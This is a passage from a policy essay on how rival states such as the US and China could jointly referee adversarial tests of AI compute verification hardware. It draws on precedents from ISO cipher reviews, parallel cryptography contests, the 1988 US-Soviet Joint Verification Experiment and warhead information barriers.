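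An international body in which both rivals have a seat might have the authority to referee. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has shown that such a body can refuse a powerful member. The NSA wanted ISO to adopt two of its ciphers, Simon and Speck, for small devices. Experts from several countries, including American allies, objected that the NSA had not explained the designs well enough, and some brought up Dual EC. ISO's cryptography group dropped both ciphers in 2018, although nobody had published a practical break of either. Later that year a different ISO group adopted them for radio tags, so a sponsor refused by one committee may still win approval from another.

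ISO decides by the votes of national delegations and does not attack hardware itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comes closer to what a verifier needs. It uses seals and cameras in other countries, and has specialists look for ways to defeat this equipment before relying on it. No comparable agency exists for AI chips. Creating one would take years, and the new agency would have to borrow its first experts from the countries it was meant to judge.

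### Parallel contests in China and the United States

Rival states could also each hold their own contest. China has done this in cryptography, adopting the method of open calls without adopting NIST's results. The Chinese Association for Cryptologic Research ran a national competition for ciphers and public-key systems from 2018 to 2020. In February 2025 the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards began a larger programme to find new public-key systems, hash functions and block ciphers, and invited proposals from around the world.

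LAC, a public-key system by Chinese cryptographers, has been judged in both countries. It won a first prize in China in January 2020, but NIST dropped it from its post-quantum competition that July, after attacks had forced several changes to it. The organisers had different criteria, so neither decision was necessarily biased. But the Chinese association appears to have published much less about its reasons than NIST did, so an outsider can't easily tell why they disagreed. Parallel contests would be far more useful if both referees had to explain their decisions in the same detail.

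Participants in both contests would need to attack the same AI compute verification design. American attackers would report to a referee that Washington trusts, and Chinese attackers to one that Beijing trusts. This would also avoid most of the legal obstacles to sending a break abroad. The two groups would probably try different attacks, so surviving both contests would be stronger evidence that the design is secure than surviving one of them twice.

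Each government would be tempted to keep some of the flaws it found secret. The referees could exchange sealed lists of findings on the same day, but neither could prove that its list was complete. The organisers could test for this by having a neutral party plant ten flaws in the samples. If the Chinese referee reported nine of them and the American referee reported two, either the American attackers were poor or somebody was holding back. But a careful government might still report the easy flaws and hide the one it wanted to use.

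### Joint testing in arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with underground nuclear tests. They signed a treaty in 1974 limiting each test to 150 kilotons, but the American government would not ratify it because it doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately enough from seismic waves. American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so a reading of 150 kilotons might have meant anything from 75 to 300. They preferred a method called CORRTEX, which estimates the yield from how fast the explosion's shock wave crushes a cable buried nearby. The Soviet side favoured seismic measurement, and so did many independent seismologists, who thought the official uncertainty was exaggerated.

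The two governments settled this by testing the methods together. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an explosion at the American test site in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured one at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both sides used both methods. In June 1990 the governments signed a new verification protocol that combined cable measurements, seismic stations and inspections, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

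The protocol also dealt with mistrust of the equipment, without requiring a neutral referee. The visiting side brought identical sets of instruments, and the host chose which to use and which to keep for examination. A visitor who had hidden a spying device in one of two sets would have had an even chance of losing it to the host's engineers. The host could also block signals unrelated to the yield.

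The experiment succeeded in good part because both leaders already wanted an agreement. Its question was also easy to answer, since an explosion has one yield and takes place at an announced time. Visiting teams used the procedures at only a few American tests before both countries stopped testing.

Measuring warheads has proved much harder, because an inspector wants to know that an object is a real warhead while its owner wants to keep the design secret. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. Their main tool was an *information barrier*, a sealed instrument that takes detailed radiation measurements but shows only a green or red light. The light could indicate, for example, whether a container held more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. American and Russian laboratories built prototypes and demonstrated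 them to each other, with the last major demonstration at the Russian weapons centre in Sarov in 2009.

The owner had to be sure that the instrument leaked no secrets, and the inspector had to be sure that its indicator light was accurate. These demands conflict, because whoever had the instrument last could have altered it. An owner will not let an instrument leave a weapons site with secret data in its memory, and an inspector can't fully trust one that has stayed at the site. The Trilateral Initiative ended with a draft legal agreement and no warhead material under inspection, partly because of technical doubts but also because both governments had lost interest.

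Later researchers tried to reduce the trust required. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without ever recording the secret design information. The owner preloads simple neutron detectors with the exact opposite of the pattern that a genuine warhead should produce. If the object is genuine, the two patterns cancel into a uniform reading that reveals nothing about the design. The inspector decides at random which preloaded detectors go with which object, so an owner who prepares special detectors for a fake has a 50 per cent chance of exposure in each round and a 97 per cent chance over five rounds. Glaser and colleagues showed in 2016 that the idea worked on metal cubes. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier using a 1970s processor, reasoning that nobody could have sabotaged it back then with this use in mind.

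No treaty has yet used these systems to check individual warheads. The comparison also assumes that the inspector has one object known to be genuine, which is about as hard to obtain as a chip known to match its published design. A data centre is harder to inspect than a warhead, because a warhead stays in place and can be measured once.

### Dividing the referee's work between rivals

These precedents suggest that rivals don't have to agree on a single referee. They could negotiate the rules jointly before either side sees the designs, as the two superpowers did before the 1988 experiment. Each could pick samples at random from the other's stock. A working demonstration would settle most disputed breaks, and a panel with equal numbers from each side could judge the rest. If the panel split evenly, the organisers should publish both opinions and treat the design as unproven, so neither government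 could get a doubtful design accepted by telling its experts to vote for it.

This arrangement is slower than a contest under NIST, and either side could block it. A government that didn't want an agreement would keep finding reasons to reject samples or dispute rules. But it would also reject an unfavourable verdict from any referee, so the ability to block is a smaller drawback than it seems.

The arrangement also works less well for export controls. Smugglers would not take part, and Beijing has no reason to help perfect a system for keeping chips out of China. American officials would mainly need to persuade American companies and the countries that buy their chips. NIST might be credible enough to them if it kept its distance from the enforcement office and let outsiders confirm the breaks. Lucid has one organisation build the system and another attack it, which would be a reasonable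 starting point.

### The US-China dialogue of September 2026

The two governments now have a forum where they could discuss a joint test. During President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it AI throughout, and neither report mentions verification.

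Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the US Treasury Secretary's account that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. It would be very hard to verify anyway, because an inspector can't tell from a chip whether an officer read a recommendation before approving it.

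The two governments could run a joint test without first agreeing on an AI treaty. The 1988 experiment took place before the testing treaty was ratified and was meant to find out which measurements both sides could accept. A test today could be small, perhaps of one network tap or one enclosure without an AI chip inside, with each country's engineers attacking it in the other's laboratory. The incident channel might also be useful. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify, so the governments could still agree to include confirmed breaks in shared equipment and to have both sides told at the same time.
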